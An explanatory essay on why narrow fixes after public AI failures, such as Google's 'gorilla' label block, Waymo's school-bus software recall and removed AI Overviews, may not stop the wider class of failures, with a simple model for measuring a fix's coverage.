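# Narrow fixes after AI incidents and whether they stop the underlying failure

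## Triggers, failure classes and fixes

After an AI system fails in public, its developer usually changes something within days. The change is often narrow. A narrow change stops the reported failure, and perhaps close copies of it, but the system can still fail in similar ways. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much of the harm came from cases like the reported one.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not do enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy was a software update. Drivers had to opt into part of it and could later switch that part off. Some cars crashed after receiving the update, and in April 2024 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into the remedy (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, NHTSA, 2024).

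### The terms

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and the chatbot replies with an adult dose. The parent's question is the trigger, the input that set off the reported failure. The mechanism is the chain of causes inside the system that led from the question to the harmful answer. Perhaps the chatbot searched the web, found a page on adult doses and copied the figure.

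The failure class is much larger than the trigger. It includes every question the chatbot would answer with an unsafe dose, whatever the cause. A question about ibuprofen and the parent's own question in Spanish are both in the class, and each is a variant of the trigger. Several mechanisms can cause failures in one class. For example, the same chatbot might also confuse milligrams with millilitres, an error unrelated to the web page.

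The developer could block every question that contains both "paracetamol" and "toddler". This is a narrow patch, which acts on the trigger and its near copies but leaves the rest of the class unchanged. A class-level fix removes the mechanisms behind the class. For instance, the chatbot could take every dose from a table that pharmacists have checked, and give no dose when the table has no entry. While engineers build that, the developer might switch off all answers about medicines. This is containment, a quick measure that limits harm while people look for the cause.

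The failure class goes by harm, not by cause. This matters because the alternative makes fixes look better than they are. If the class were "unsafe doses copied from pages about adults", a fix for the copying would deal with all of it by definition, and the children who got millilitres instead of milligrams would not appear in the count. US vehicle law takes a similar line. NHTSA (2016), in a bulletin on automated driving technology, explains that the agency can find a defect from a part's failure record alone, without a root cause. It needs a significant number of failures in normal operation, and normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. (Knowledge of the cause can also be sufficient. Once the agency knows why a piece of software is hazardous, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet.)

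### A simple model of coverage

Write F for the failure class and B for the set of inputs that a fix blocks. Give each input a weight equal to its share of real use, so that common questions count for more than rare ones. The weight of a set is then the share of all uses that fall inside it, and three quantities describe the fix:

- Coverage = weight of the part of F inside B, divided by the weight of F
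- Overblocking = weight of the harmless inputs inside B
- Residual rate = weight of the part of F outside B

Coverage is a share of failures. The other two are rates, measured per use or, for a car, per mile or per encounter with a particular situation.

Suppose the chatbot receives a million questions and, without a patch, would answer 100 of them with an unsafe dose. The patch blocks 27 of those unsafe answers. It also blocks 400 harmless questions from parents, such as whether a toddler can take paracetamol with milk. Coverage is 27%, the residual rate is 73 per million and overblocking is 400 per million.

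The same patch can sound good or bad depending on which figure the developer publishes. It refuses only 0.04% of harmless questions, but that amounts to about 15 for every unsafe answer it prevents. At ten million questions a day, the chatbot gave 1,000 unsafe doses daily before the patch and gives 730 after it. If use then grows by 37%, the daily number returns to 1,000. Retyping the parent's original question reveals none of this, because the patch now stops that question every time.

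Coverage also depends on how the developer defines F. Suppose the class is all unsafe medical advice, which occurs 500 times in a million uses. The patch still stops 27 cases, but its coverage is now 5.4%. If the class is only unsafe answers to questions that contain both blocked words, coverage is 100%, but this figure is useless because the class includes only cases the patch blocks. A coverage figure should therefore be reported with the definition of the class.

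The weights come from how people use the system, so coverage can change without any change to the patch. The table starts from the worked example and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Unsafe answers stopped, per million uses | Unsafe answers that get through, per million uses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 73 | 27% |
| A third of the parents whom the patch would have protected reword the question and get an unsafe dose | 18 | 82 | 18% |
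| Half of all use moves to Spanish, where no question contains both blocked words | 13.5 | 86.5 | 13.5% |
| The incident makes the news, and 300 of the million uses are people retyping the original question | 327 | 73 | 82% |

The Spanish row is based on the assumption that Spanish questions lead to unsafe doses as often as English ones did before the patch. Self-driving cars face the same kind of change in conditions when winter comes, or when an operator starts service in a city with different roads.

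In the last row, which matters most after a real incident, coverage triples but no more parents are safe. The extra questions come from journalists and curious people trying the famous case, which the patch blocks. These questions don't affect the residual rate, which stays at 73 per million. But if the news scares parents into asking a pharmacist instead, fewer dangerous questions arrive and the residual rate drops for reasons unrelated to the patch. Telling these situations apart requires both figures.

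So far each input has been either in F or out of it, which is too neat for a language model. The same question can get a safe dose on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. To allow for this, give each input *x* a weight *w(x)* and a probability of failure *f(x)*. The failure rate before the fix is the sum of *w(x)f(x)* over all inputs. If the fix changes the probability of failure to *g(x)*, then

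coverage = 1 − (sum of *w(x)g(x)*) / (sum of *w(x)f(x)*).

For a plain block, *g* is zero inside B and equal to *f* everywhere else, and the formula gives the same answer as before. The formula also covers fixes that make failure less likely without blocking anything, such as a warning or a round of retraining. The result is negative when a fix causes more failures of the class than it prevents.

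The model counts every failure equally, so the developer should also weight cases by severity. If one of the 73 remaining answers would kill a child and most of the 27 prevented ones would have caused a stomach ache, 27% overstates what the patch achieved. Developers also can't know *w* and *f* exactly, so they estimate coverage by testing variants and failure rates by counting failures in use.

### Where a fix can act

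A developer can intervene at six places: the input, the model, the output, the session, the operating conditions and the human supervisor.

An input filter stops a query before it reaches the model, like the patch on "paracetamol" and "toddler". An output filter discards or alters the result after the model runs. Google did this when it removed the label "gorilla" from Photos after the app applied it to Black people. A session limit caps the length of a conversation or clears its memory, which helps when the failure builds up over many turns. Operating limits prevent the system from being used in places or weather, at speeds, or with groups of users where it fails.

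Some fixes give the human supervisor, such as a driver or reviewer, louder warnings or closer attention checks, while the AI system keeps making the same mistakes. The coverage of these fixes depends on how many people respond in time and how many leave the feature switched on.

Only a change to the model, through retraining or new code, alters the behaviour at its source. Even that can be narrow. If a developer trains a model only on the question that made the news, it may handle that question and still fail on its variants. A crude limit outside the model, by contrast, can have very high coverage. Switching off all medical answers stops every unsafe dose, but it also blocks every useful answer about medicine. It leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the failure can return if someone switches the feature back on.

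Developers tend to start with filters, caps and warnings, and they have reasonable grounds for doing so. On the first day they know the trigger but usually not the mechanism. An engineer can write a filter in an afternoon and remove it the next morning if it causes problems. Retraining takes longer and can change the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the developer has to repeat its tests. A filter also produces an immediate, visible result when reporters are typing in the trigger.

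All of this is sensible as containment, and sometimes a narrow patch is almost all that's needed. For example, if a chatbot gives out one wrong phone number for one clinic, correcting that entry may deal with nearly the whole class of failures. The trouble starts when the filter works on the trigger, the reporters go away and the engineers move on. The same code can be a stopgap or a permanent fix, depending on whether anyone is still looking for the mechanism.

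### How a US software recall works

US law sets the procedure for fixing safety defects in cars. NHTSA treats software and later updates to it as vehicle equipment, so a dangerous flaw in driving software calls for a recall just as a cracking wheel does. The manufacturer must file a defect report within five working days after it or the agency determines that a safety defect exists. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires the manufacturer to identify the affected vehicles, say how they differ from similar ones outside the recall, and describe the defect and its risk. It must also provide a chronology of the events behind the decision and a plan for the remedy, though these can follow later if they are not ready. Under the U.S. Code, the remedy is free to the owner, and the manufacturer chooses between repair, replacement and a refund. Repairing software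 generally means new code, which many manufacturers can send to the car wirelessly, as an over-the-air update. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy works, it can open an investigation called a recall query, as it did for Tesla's. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, an undated booklet for owners, says such an investigation can widen the recall to more vehicles or change the remedy. The agency aims to finish a recall query within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

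In the defect report, the manufacturer must estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. This makes sense for a batch of wheels, some of which have cracks, but it fits software badly. Every car on the same software version may have the same flaw, and the cars differ in how often they encounter the situation that triggers it. The agency can't learn from an estimate of 100% how large the failure class is.

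Over-the-air recalls are no longer unusual. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles. About 4.4 million of those vehicles, or 15%, were in recalls that manufacturers remedied at least partly by over-the-air update.

In most recalls, owners keep driving the car while they wait for the repair, though some recalls come with advice not to drive it or to park it away from buildings. The U.S. Code bars dealers from delivering a new car under recall, and rental companies from renting one out, until it is repaired, with an exception for rental cars that a temporary measure has made safe. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) explains that the agency cannot make private owners get the repair, and that the ban on selling unrepaired new cars does not cover used ones. On average, owners had the repair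 done on 65.8% of the vehicles in recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, and on around 87% of vehicles up to three years old.

A recall's completion rate, the share of cars that received the remedy, is different from its coverage, the share of failures that the remedy prevents. If two thirds of a fleet receive an update that prevents 27% of failures in the cars that have it, the fleet avoids only 18% of failures, assuming that failures are spread evenly between updated cars and the rest. Sending the update wirelessly helps with completion. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in November 2026 that such recalls usually reach high completion rates, according to a Chinese trade report, 网通社's *美国NHTSA推进车辆召回机制改革，将OTA升级作为提升修复率核心路径* (2026). Wireless delivery does not improve coverage, so an update that reaches every car still prevents only 27% of failures.

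## Finding the failure class from one incident

A public failure usually reaches the developer as a single case, such as a screenshot, a video or a complaint. From that case the developer has to work out what else would fail. The work has four steps:

1. Reconstruct the chain of causes, from what the system sensed or read to what it did.
2. Change one condition of the incident at a time and check whether the failure still happens.
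3. Define the failure class by its harm, and leave the cause out of the definition.
4. List every mechanism that could produce that harm, including those that played no part in the incident.

After the second step the developer may already have a cause to fix, but fixing it may not stop the failure. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, found a cause in 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. It had updated every affected car by 17 November, but its cars passed more stopped school buses in the following weeks.

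In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its left side. Children may then cross the road.

### Reconstructing the incident

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta, Georgia, and came upon the right side of a school bus. The bus had its red lights on and its stop arm out, along with its crossing arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then turned right briefly to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove off along its left side. The car passed close to students who were getting off.

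NHTSA knew of only this one incident, from a media report. But Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. It opened an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo said that the bus partly blocked a driveway and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to the news report *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. That explains one step in the failure, but not whether the software recognised a school bus at all, how it interpreted the crossing arm, or why the car set off again after stopping.

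Finding the failure class from one incident takes records from inside the system. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in use during every known incident, video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it, video of any help that remote staff gave, and a short explanation of the car's decision. For a chatbot, the equivalents would be the model version, the full conversation, the hidden instructions and any web pages it retrieved.

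### Changing one condition at a time

An engineer who can replay the Atlanta drive in a simulator might move the bus until its stop arm is in plain view and change nothing else. If the car now waits, visibility mattered. Next, the engineer could put the bus back and load the previous software release. Further runs could vary the make of bus, the pattern of its lights, the car's direction of approach, the number of lanes, or whether another vehicle is behind the bus.

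Starting from the case that failed is best because some failures need two conditions together. Removing either condition from that case stops the failure, which shows the engineer that both matter. If the engineer instead adds one condition at a time to a case that has neither, nothing changes, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The cause Waymo found was of this kind. Its cars have a feature that makes them get out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo gave this account in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety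 Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature was older than the release, but Waymo says this impeding error appeared only with the new predictions, so by its account the error required both.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day, but Waymo did not say whether this was the same event. Its engineers identified the error in October while studying a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

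The new software prioritises staying still for a bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report on 10 December. The recall put no new software on the cars because it covered an update that had already been in place for three weeks.

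Waymo corrected the priority that made its cars go forward, rather than just programming them to avoid one street in Atlanta. But the cars could also pass buses for other reasons.

### Naming the harm

Waymo's recall report describes the defect as a car that was "stopped or stopping" for a school bus proceeding again too early. NHTSA's information request from a week earlier covers any case, whatever the cause, in which a Waymo car passes a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so, is just finishing, or has its stop arm out. The request therefore covers a car that never slows down, which Waymo's description of the defect leaves out.

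Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations it had linked to the impeding error, all between 25 September and 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, alone had video of 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. So at least seven of the Austin violations either had a different cause or were cases Waymo had not yet linked to this error. Any that happened before the August release reached the cars must have had a different cause. According to Waymo's chronology, its engineers were looking into "increased rates" of passing, which suggests that some cars were already passing buses before the release.

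A class can also be too wide to be useful. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). "Endangering children near schools" would cover both this crash and the school bus violations, but we would learn little about either from a count of that class. A workable test is whether the system should have done the same thing in every case. For the buses, the car should stop and stay stopped until the signals end. Local law affects borderline cases, since states differ on when oncoming traffic has to stop. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its cars treat school buses differently from place to place.

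### Austin's count after the update

Austin is an unusually good place to observe this failure class because its school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, School Transportation News). In a city without such cameras, most illegal passes would leave no public record.

On 5 November 2025 Waymo told the Austin Independent School District in a letter that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter. In one of them, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

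Those five violations are weak evidence against the update, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November. The five violations do show that the letter was premature.

The district demanded containment: Waymo was to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would agree to this, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo chose the recall and kept driving. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

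The violations that followed are harder to attribute to old software. The 20th came on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo told the district that the problem was fixed, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Videos from 11, 12 and 19 December show three more, and another on 12 January 2026 brought the total to 24, according to Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*. By then Waymo had paid about $7,200 in fines, which matches 24 tickets at $300 each.

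In early December the district also helped Waymo study the problem by supplying a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, told School Transportation News that there were "another two or three violations" afterwards.

Waymo described the session as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". Light patterns should make little difference to the impeding error, which concerns what a car does after it has begun to yield to a bus. They would matter a great deal if the car had trouble recognising that the signals were on. Waymo has not said that it found such a problem, but the session suggests that its engineers thought one was possible.

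### The wrong answer of 12 January

The best-documented incident after the update has a different cause from the one in the recall report. The account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall. Education Week (2026) reports that the board opened an investigation into the Austin incidents on 23 January 2026 and that the district had counted 23 of them.

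At about 7:55 in the morning on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and both of its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) places the car behind the bus, which is wrong. The difference matters for a reconstruction, because the two positions give the car different views of the signals.)

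While the Waymo car waited, three human drivers passed the bus on its own side of the road. The car then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver passed, the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

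The car stopped, then left after a human assistant told it that there was no active school bus, so the impeding error isn't needed to explain its behavior. A different answer alone might have kept the car there, but the NTSB does not report what it would have done after a "Yes".

The design of the question deserves as much attention as the person who answered it. The mistaken "No" sent an empty car past a bus that was loading children, while a mistaken "Yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. When one wrong answer is so much more dangerous than the other, a developer can require stronger evidence before the car acts on it, for instance by having a second person confirm it or by keeping the car still until its own cameras show the stop arm folded away.

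NHTSA had already asked about this part of the system in a December letter, almost six weeks before the incident. Its first question was about the role of remote assistance and the criteria the car or the assistant uses to decide that it may pass a stopped bus. NHTSA also asked how the cars detect and classify school buses, and what "failure mechanism(s)" lay behind the behaviour. An investigator who examines a system part by part can find a weak point before it causes an incident.

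### Matching incidents to mechanisms

Soon after the January incident, Philip Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation did not match the videos. He wrote that in many of the clips the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, and that at least one car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. Hafezizadeh similarly observed that some cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, stopping and then driving on, while others did not stop at all.

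The impeding error arises while the car is yielding, so it could explain why a car stops or slows and then leaves, but it is a poor explanation for a car that never slows. To find other possible failures, one can follow a car's approach to a bus from start to finish and ask how each stage could lead to the car passing the bus.

| How a car could come to pass the bus | Evidence | Would the new priority for staying still prevent it? |
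|---|---|---|
| It stops or slows, judges that it is impeding the bus and drives on | 12 citations that Waymo linked to this error | Yes, if it works as Waymo describes |
| Something hides the lights and stop arm | Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident | No |
| It sees the bus but does not recognise the signals | No confirmed case; the data collection on light patterns suggests that Waymo considered it | No |
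| It recognises the signals but brakes too late | Perhaps the car that stopped when it was almost past the bus | No |
| A remote assistant wrongly reports that there is no active bus | Austin, 12 January 2026 | No |

The last column covers only the change of priority. Waymo's unspecified "other enhancements" in the same update may have helped with some of the remaining rows.

Public evidence is not enough to assign most of the later incidents to a row. In one of the December videos, the car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed. This could be the impeding error, since the recall report covers cars that were still "stopping", or the car could equally have misread the lights and slowed because there were people in the road. Both would look the same on a bus camera, and telling them apart would require the car's own logs. The NTSB also lists a 14 January incident involving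 a bus on a special-needs route, but does not describe what the car did.

If the impeding error caused the December incidents, the update did not work and Waymo's engineers should find out why. If other mechanisms caused them, the update may have completely fixed the error it was written for, and strengthening it would not help. The update may also have replaced some failures with failures of another kind, because a car that waits longer has more time to ask a remote assistant for advice and so more chances to receive a wrong answer. There is no public evidence that this happened, but a developer who makes a system more cautious should check whether the added caution causes new failures.

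### The recall query and the dispute over the record

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents" in its earlier investigation, and a majority of them came after 17 November 2025. These details come from the agency's opening document, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). How much the timing proves depends on how many buses the cars met before and after that date. The query replaces the investigation that began with the Atlanta video and will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA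 has not yet concluded that the fix failed.

The public can't check the majority because NHTSA marked both the total and Waymo's own count as confidential. The published figures differ. The opening document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district, while a Reuters report in Claims Journal gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The 19 is the district's figure from November 2025 and excludes violations after the update.

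Waymo's public position has changed over the year. In a January 2026 statement, included in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". It also said its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. In November 2026 it said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

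The pedestrian figure may well be right, but it covers all of Waymo's driving and doesn't measure how often the cars pass school buses, since none of the passes in the recall report led to a collision. The statement about citations is more relevant. If cars in Austin got no tickets for the rest of the school year and the following autumn, where every district bus has a camera, something probably improved. But citations miss part of the failure class. Waymo's first known case, on 22 September 2025, produced no citation, and the company found it through internal monitoring. Waymo also hasn't said what it changed, so outsiders can't tell which mechanisms it removed.

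Koopman thinks Waymo should have stopped operating near school buses until it could show that it had solved the problem. He counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but according to the recall report, the recall's remedy was the November update. His broader complaint, that Waymo's cars went on passing buses after the company announced that the problem was fixed, is harder to answer.

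Koopman also disputes the comparison with human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in the Austin area, or 12 for every 100 cars, while he estimates a rate of about 1% for human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing its buses, and about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo's cars all use the same driving system, so on this view a single driver had received 24 tickets.

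The per-car comparison is rough because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. A fair comparison would divide each group's illegal passes by the number of stopped school buses it met. If a robotaxi met 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car, the two rates would be equal. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, but neither Waymo's public statements nor Koopman's estimate uses that number.

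## Blocking labels and queries

Waymo changed its driving software to deal with the error it found. The developer of a photo app or a search engine can respond more quickly by leaving the model unchanged and keeping a list of labels or queries to block. Google did this with photo labels in 2015 and with some health searches in 2026.

### How a blocklist works

A photo app like those of 2015 runs each picture through a classifier, a model that gives a score to each label in a fixed set. Suppose the app keeps every label that scores above 0.5, and a photo of two friends scores 0.88 for "person", 0.71 for "outdoors" and 0.64 for "gorilla". The app stores all three labels, so a search for "gorilla" returns the photo of the two friends.

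The developer can block the word in two places. An output block deletes the label "gorilla" after the classifier has run, before the app stores or displays it. A query block keeps the stored labels but returns no results when somebody searches for the word. The choice matters if the app uses its labels for more than search. With only a query block, an app that sorts photos into albums could still put the two friends in an album called "Gorillas".

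Under either block, the classifier still gives the photo 0.64 for "gorilla". The list is ordinary code that runs before or after the model and does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that turn a picture into scores. Whatever made the classifier confuse two people with an ape is therefore still there. If the photo also scores 0.55 for "chimpanzee", that label appears until someone adds it to the list.

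In a search engine that uses an AI model to write answers, a query block is an input filter. If a query is on the block list, the search engine shows ordinary links without running the model, but the same question in other words still reaches the model.

A list of exact phrases blocks only the queries that contain them. The developer can add plurals, misspellings, synonyms and translations, or use a second model to judge whether a query is about, say, medicine. Both methods catch more variants, but the second model makes mistakes, so the developer loses the main appeal of a list, which is knowing exactly what will be blocked.

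### Google Photos since 2015

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. At the end of June, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", a word long used as a racist insult. Google apologised and stopped applying the label to groups of photos.

It also promised two longer-term fixes, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. One concerned "words to be careful about in photos of people". The other was better recognition of dark-skinned faces, which would change the model. The first sounds like a more selective blocklist that would suppress "gorilla" only when a photo contains a person, leaving zoo pictures searchable. But that works only if the app detects the person, and it may not if it has just labeled them an ape.

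Two former Google employees later told The New York Times that the problem arose because the company had not put enough photos of Black people in the system's training data (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). They added that too few employees had tried the feature before its release to reveal it.

Outsiders have tested the app twice. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested it on 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app was good at finding pandas and poodles but returned "no results" for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys worked as long as they left out the word "monkey". This is a clear sign that the app was blocking words, since it could evidently recognise the animals.

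WIRED then uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas from two conservation organisations. Searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" found some of them, but the rest were hard to find by any search. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had removed "gorilla" from both searches (a query block) and image tags (an output block) after the 2015 incident, and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

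The New York Times tested four companies' products with a much smaller set of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and most other animals. It found no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them.

| Search term in Google Photos | Result in 2018 | Result in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
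| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |

The block seems to have widened between the two tests. Google told the newspaper that it had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". The app still found lemurs, which are more distantly related to humans.

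Apple Photos gave nearly the same results. It found other animals accurately but missed most primates, and a search for "gorilla" worked only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment, so its block is inferred from this pattern. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, which suggests weak search rather than a block. Amazon Photos returned results for every term but matched too broadly, and a search for gorillas brought up a range of primates.

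In September 2024, Google gave some US users early access to Ask Photos, a conversational search for Google Photos that runs on its Gemini model (Aspinall, 2024, *Improved search in Google Photos*). After complaints, it agreed to add a switch back to the classic search (Ars Technica, 2026, *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search*). Nobody seems to have published a retest of "gorilla" on Ask Photos. The Museum of Failure's undated exhibit text, *Google PHOTOS*, states that the block is still in place but cites no test.

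The Gemini version still blocks some words. In August 2026 a user complained that neither Ask Photos nor classic search would return their own pictures for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints". Another word for the same plant brought them up, and searches for beer worked normally, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). Google probably applied a filter meant for chatbot requests to a search of private photos. If so, this is overblocking with very little benefit, because finding a picture one already owns harms nobody.

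### What a deleted label hides

The 2018 and 2023 tests show that users lost a function and that Google did not trust its system enough to restore it. They don't show that the classifier still confused Black people with gorillas, because the results would have been the same if Google had completely fixed the classifier in 2016 and left the list in place.

Testing whether the error persists requires switching off the blocklist, running the classifier on a large and varied set of photos of people, and counting how often an ape label scores above the threshold. Only Google can do this for Google Photos. WIRED uploaded more than 10,000 images from facial-recognition research, but because the ape labels were blocked, it could only search for other words. A search for "African american" returned a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black man" returned black-and-white photographs of men of any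 race. These results show that the app was poor at sorting people by race, but not whether the classifier still labels people as apes.

Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, suggested to The New York Times that Google and Apple might have been able to tell primates from people by 2023 but kept the block to protect their reputations. Google said it had improved its technology with more diverse image sets. The newspaper also tried Google Lens, which searches the web using a photo. Given a photo of a gorilla, Lens did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. The underlying model could therefore group the animals correctly, though it is unknown whether it would ever have put a person in that group.

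Evidence from other products is more troubling. If the failure class is "software labels a person as an animal", it includes labels that nobody thought to block. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested two versions of a cartoon picture. Apple's software labelled both "People", but added "Animals" only to the version with darker-skinned characters. Google Vision, an online labelling service, labelled only the darker version "Mammals". In most cases, adding a dark overlay to the skin of other cartoon characters was enough to make Google Vision label them as animals. Changing only skin colour is a good way to isolate the cause, although drawings are weaker evidence than photographs. A Google director called the result unacceptable.

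A former employee told The New York Times that Google's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals, during internal testing some years after the Photos incident. Google fixed the problem before releasing the feature to customers. Blocking one word in Photos could not have prevented this, because the camera was a separate product with its own software.

In a more recent case, described in PetaPixel's 2025 essay *Dear Apple Photos*, the photographer William Damien searched an iPhone for "dog" and found a portrait of Damien's late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. Damien had edited the picture in black and white to bring out her dark skin, and the search didn't return the other pictures of her. The error falls inside the failure class, and Apple can hardly delete the word "dog", which many owners search for often. One case doesn't show how often Apple's software makes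 the mistake, and it isn't evidence about whether Google's still does.

### Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary by Google's model that appears above the ordinary search results. Google introduced the feature widely in the US in mid-May 2024. Within days people were sharing screenshots in which it recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza and a rock a day for nutrition. GZERO Media, in *Google Search is making things up*, got an answer claiming that dogs had played in the National Football League. The article also cites a report in The Verge that Google was removing embarrassing results by hand after users posted them.

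The question behind the rock answer is an extreme case of a trigger that accounts for almost none of the failures of its kind. Google (2024) explained that practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Almost no serious pages covered the subject, but a satirical article did, and a geological software company had republished it on its website. The summary accurately reflected that page. Blocking the question would have protected almost no ordinary users, because the danger lay in all the other questions for which the only available page was a joke.

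Besides removals, Google announced "more than a dozen technical improvements", according to Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*. These included better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire, and limits on forum posts as a source of advice. Because the changes targeted the mechanisms behind bad answers, they could also help with questions that nobody had yet shared in screenshots.

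In April 2025 a different mechanism produced similar failures. When people typed invented sayings into Google followed by the word "meaning", AI Overviews explained them as though they were real. One well-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice". Nobody had written about the phrase, so the model had no satirical page to copy and made up the meaning itself. A filter on satire would not prevent this, although in both cases the user gets a confident answer with no real basis on the web.

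#### The liver tests

The errors of January 2026 were more serious. The Guardian found AI Overviews that gave "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with liver disease could read such a range, conclude that their result was fine and put off seeing a doctor.

Google then withdrew the summaries for two questions, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". Two days after The Guardian reported the removals, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced an AI Overview. Users saw short extracts from ordinary web pages instead.

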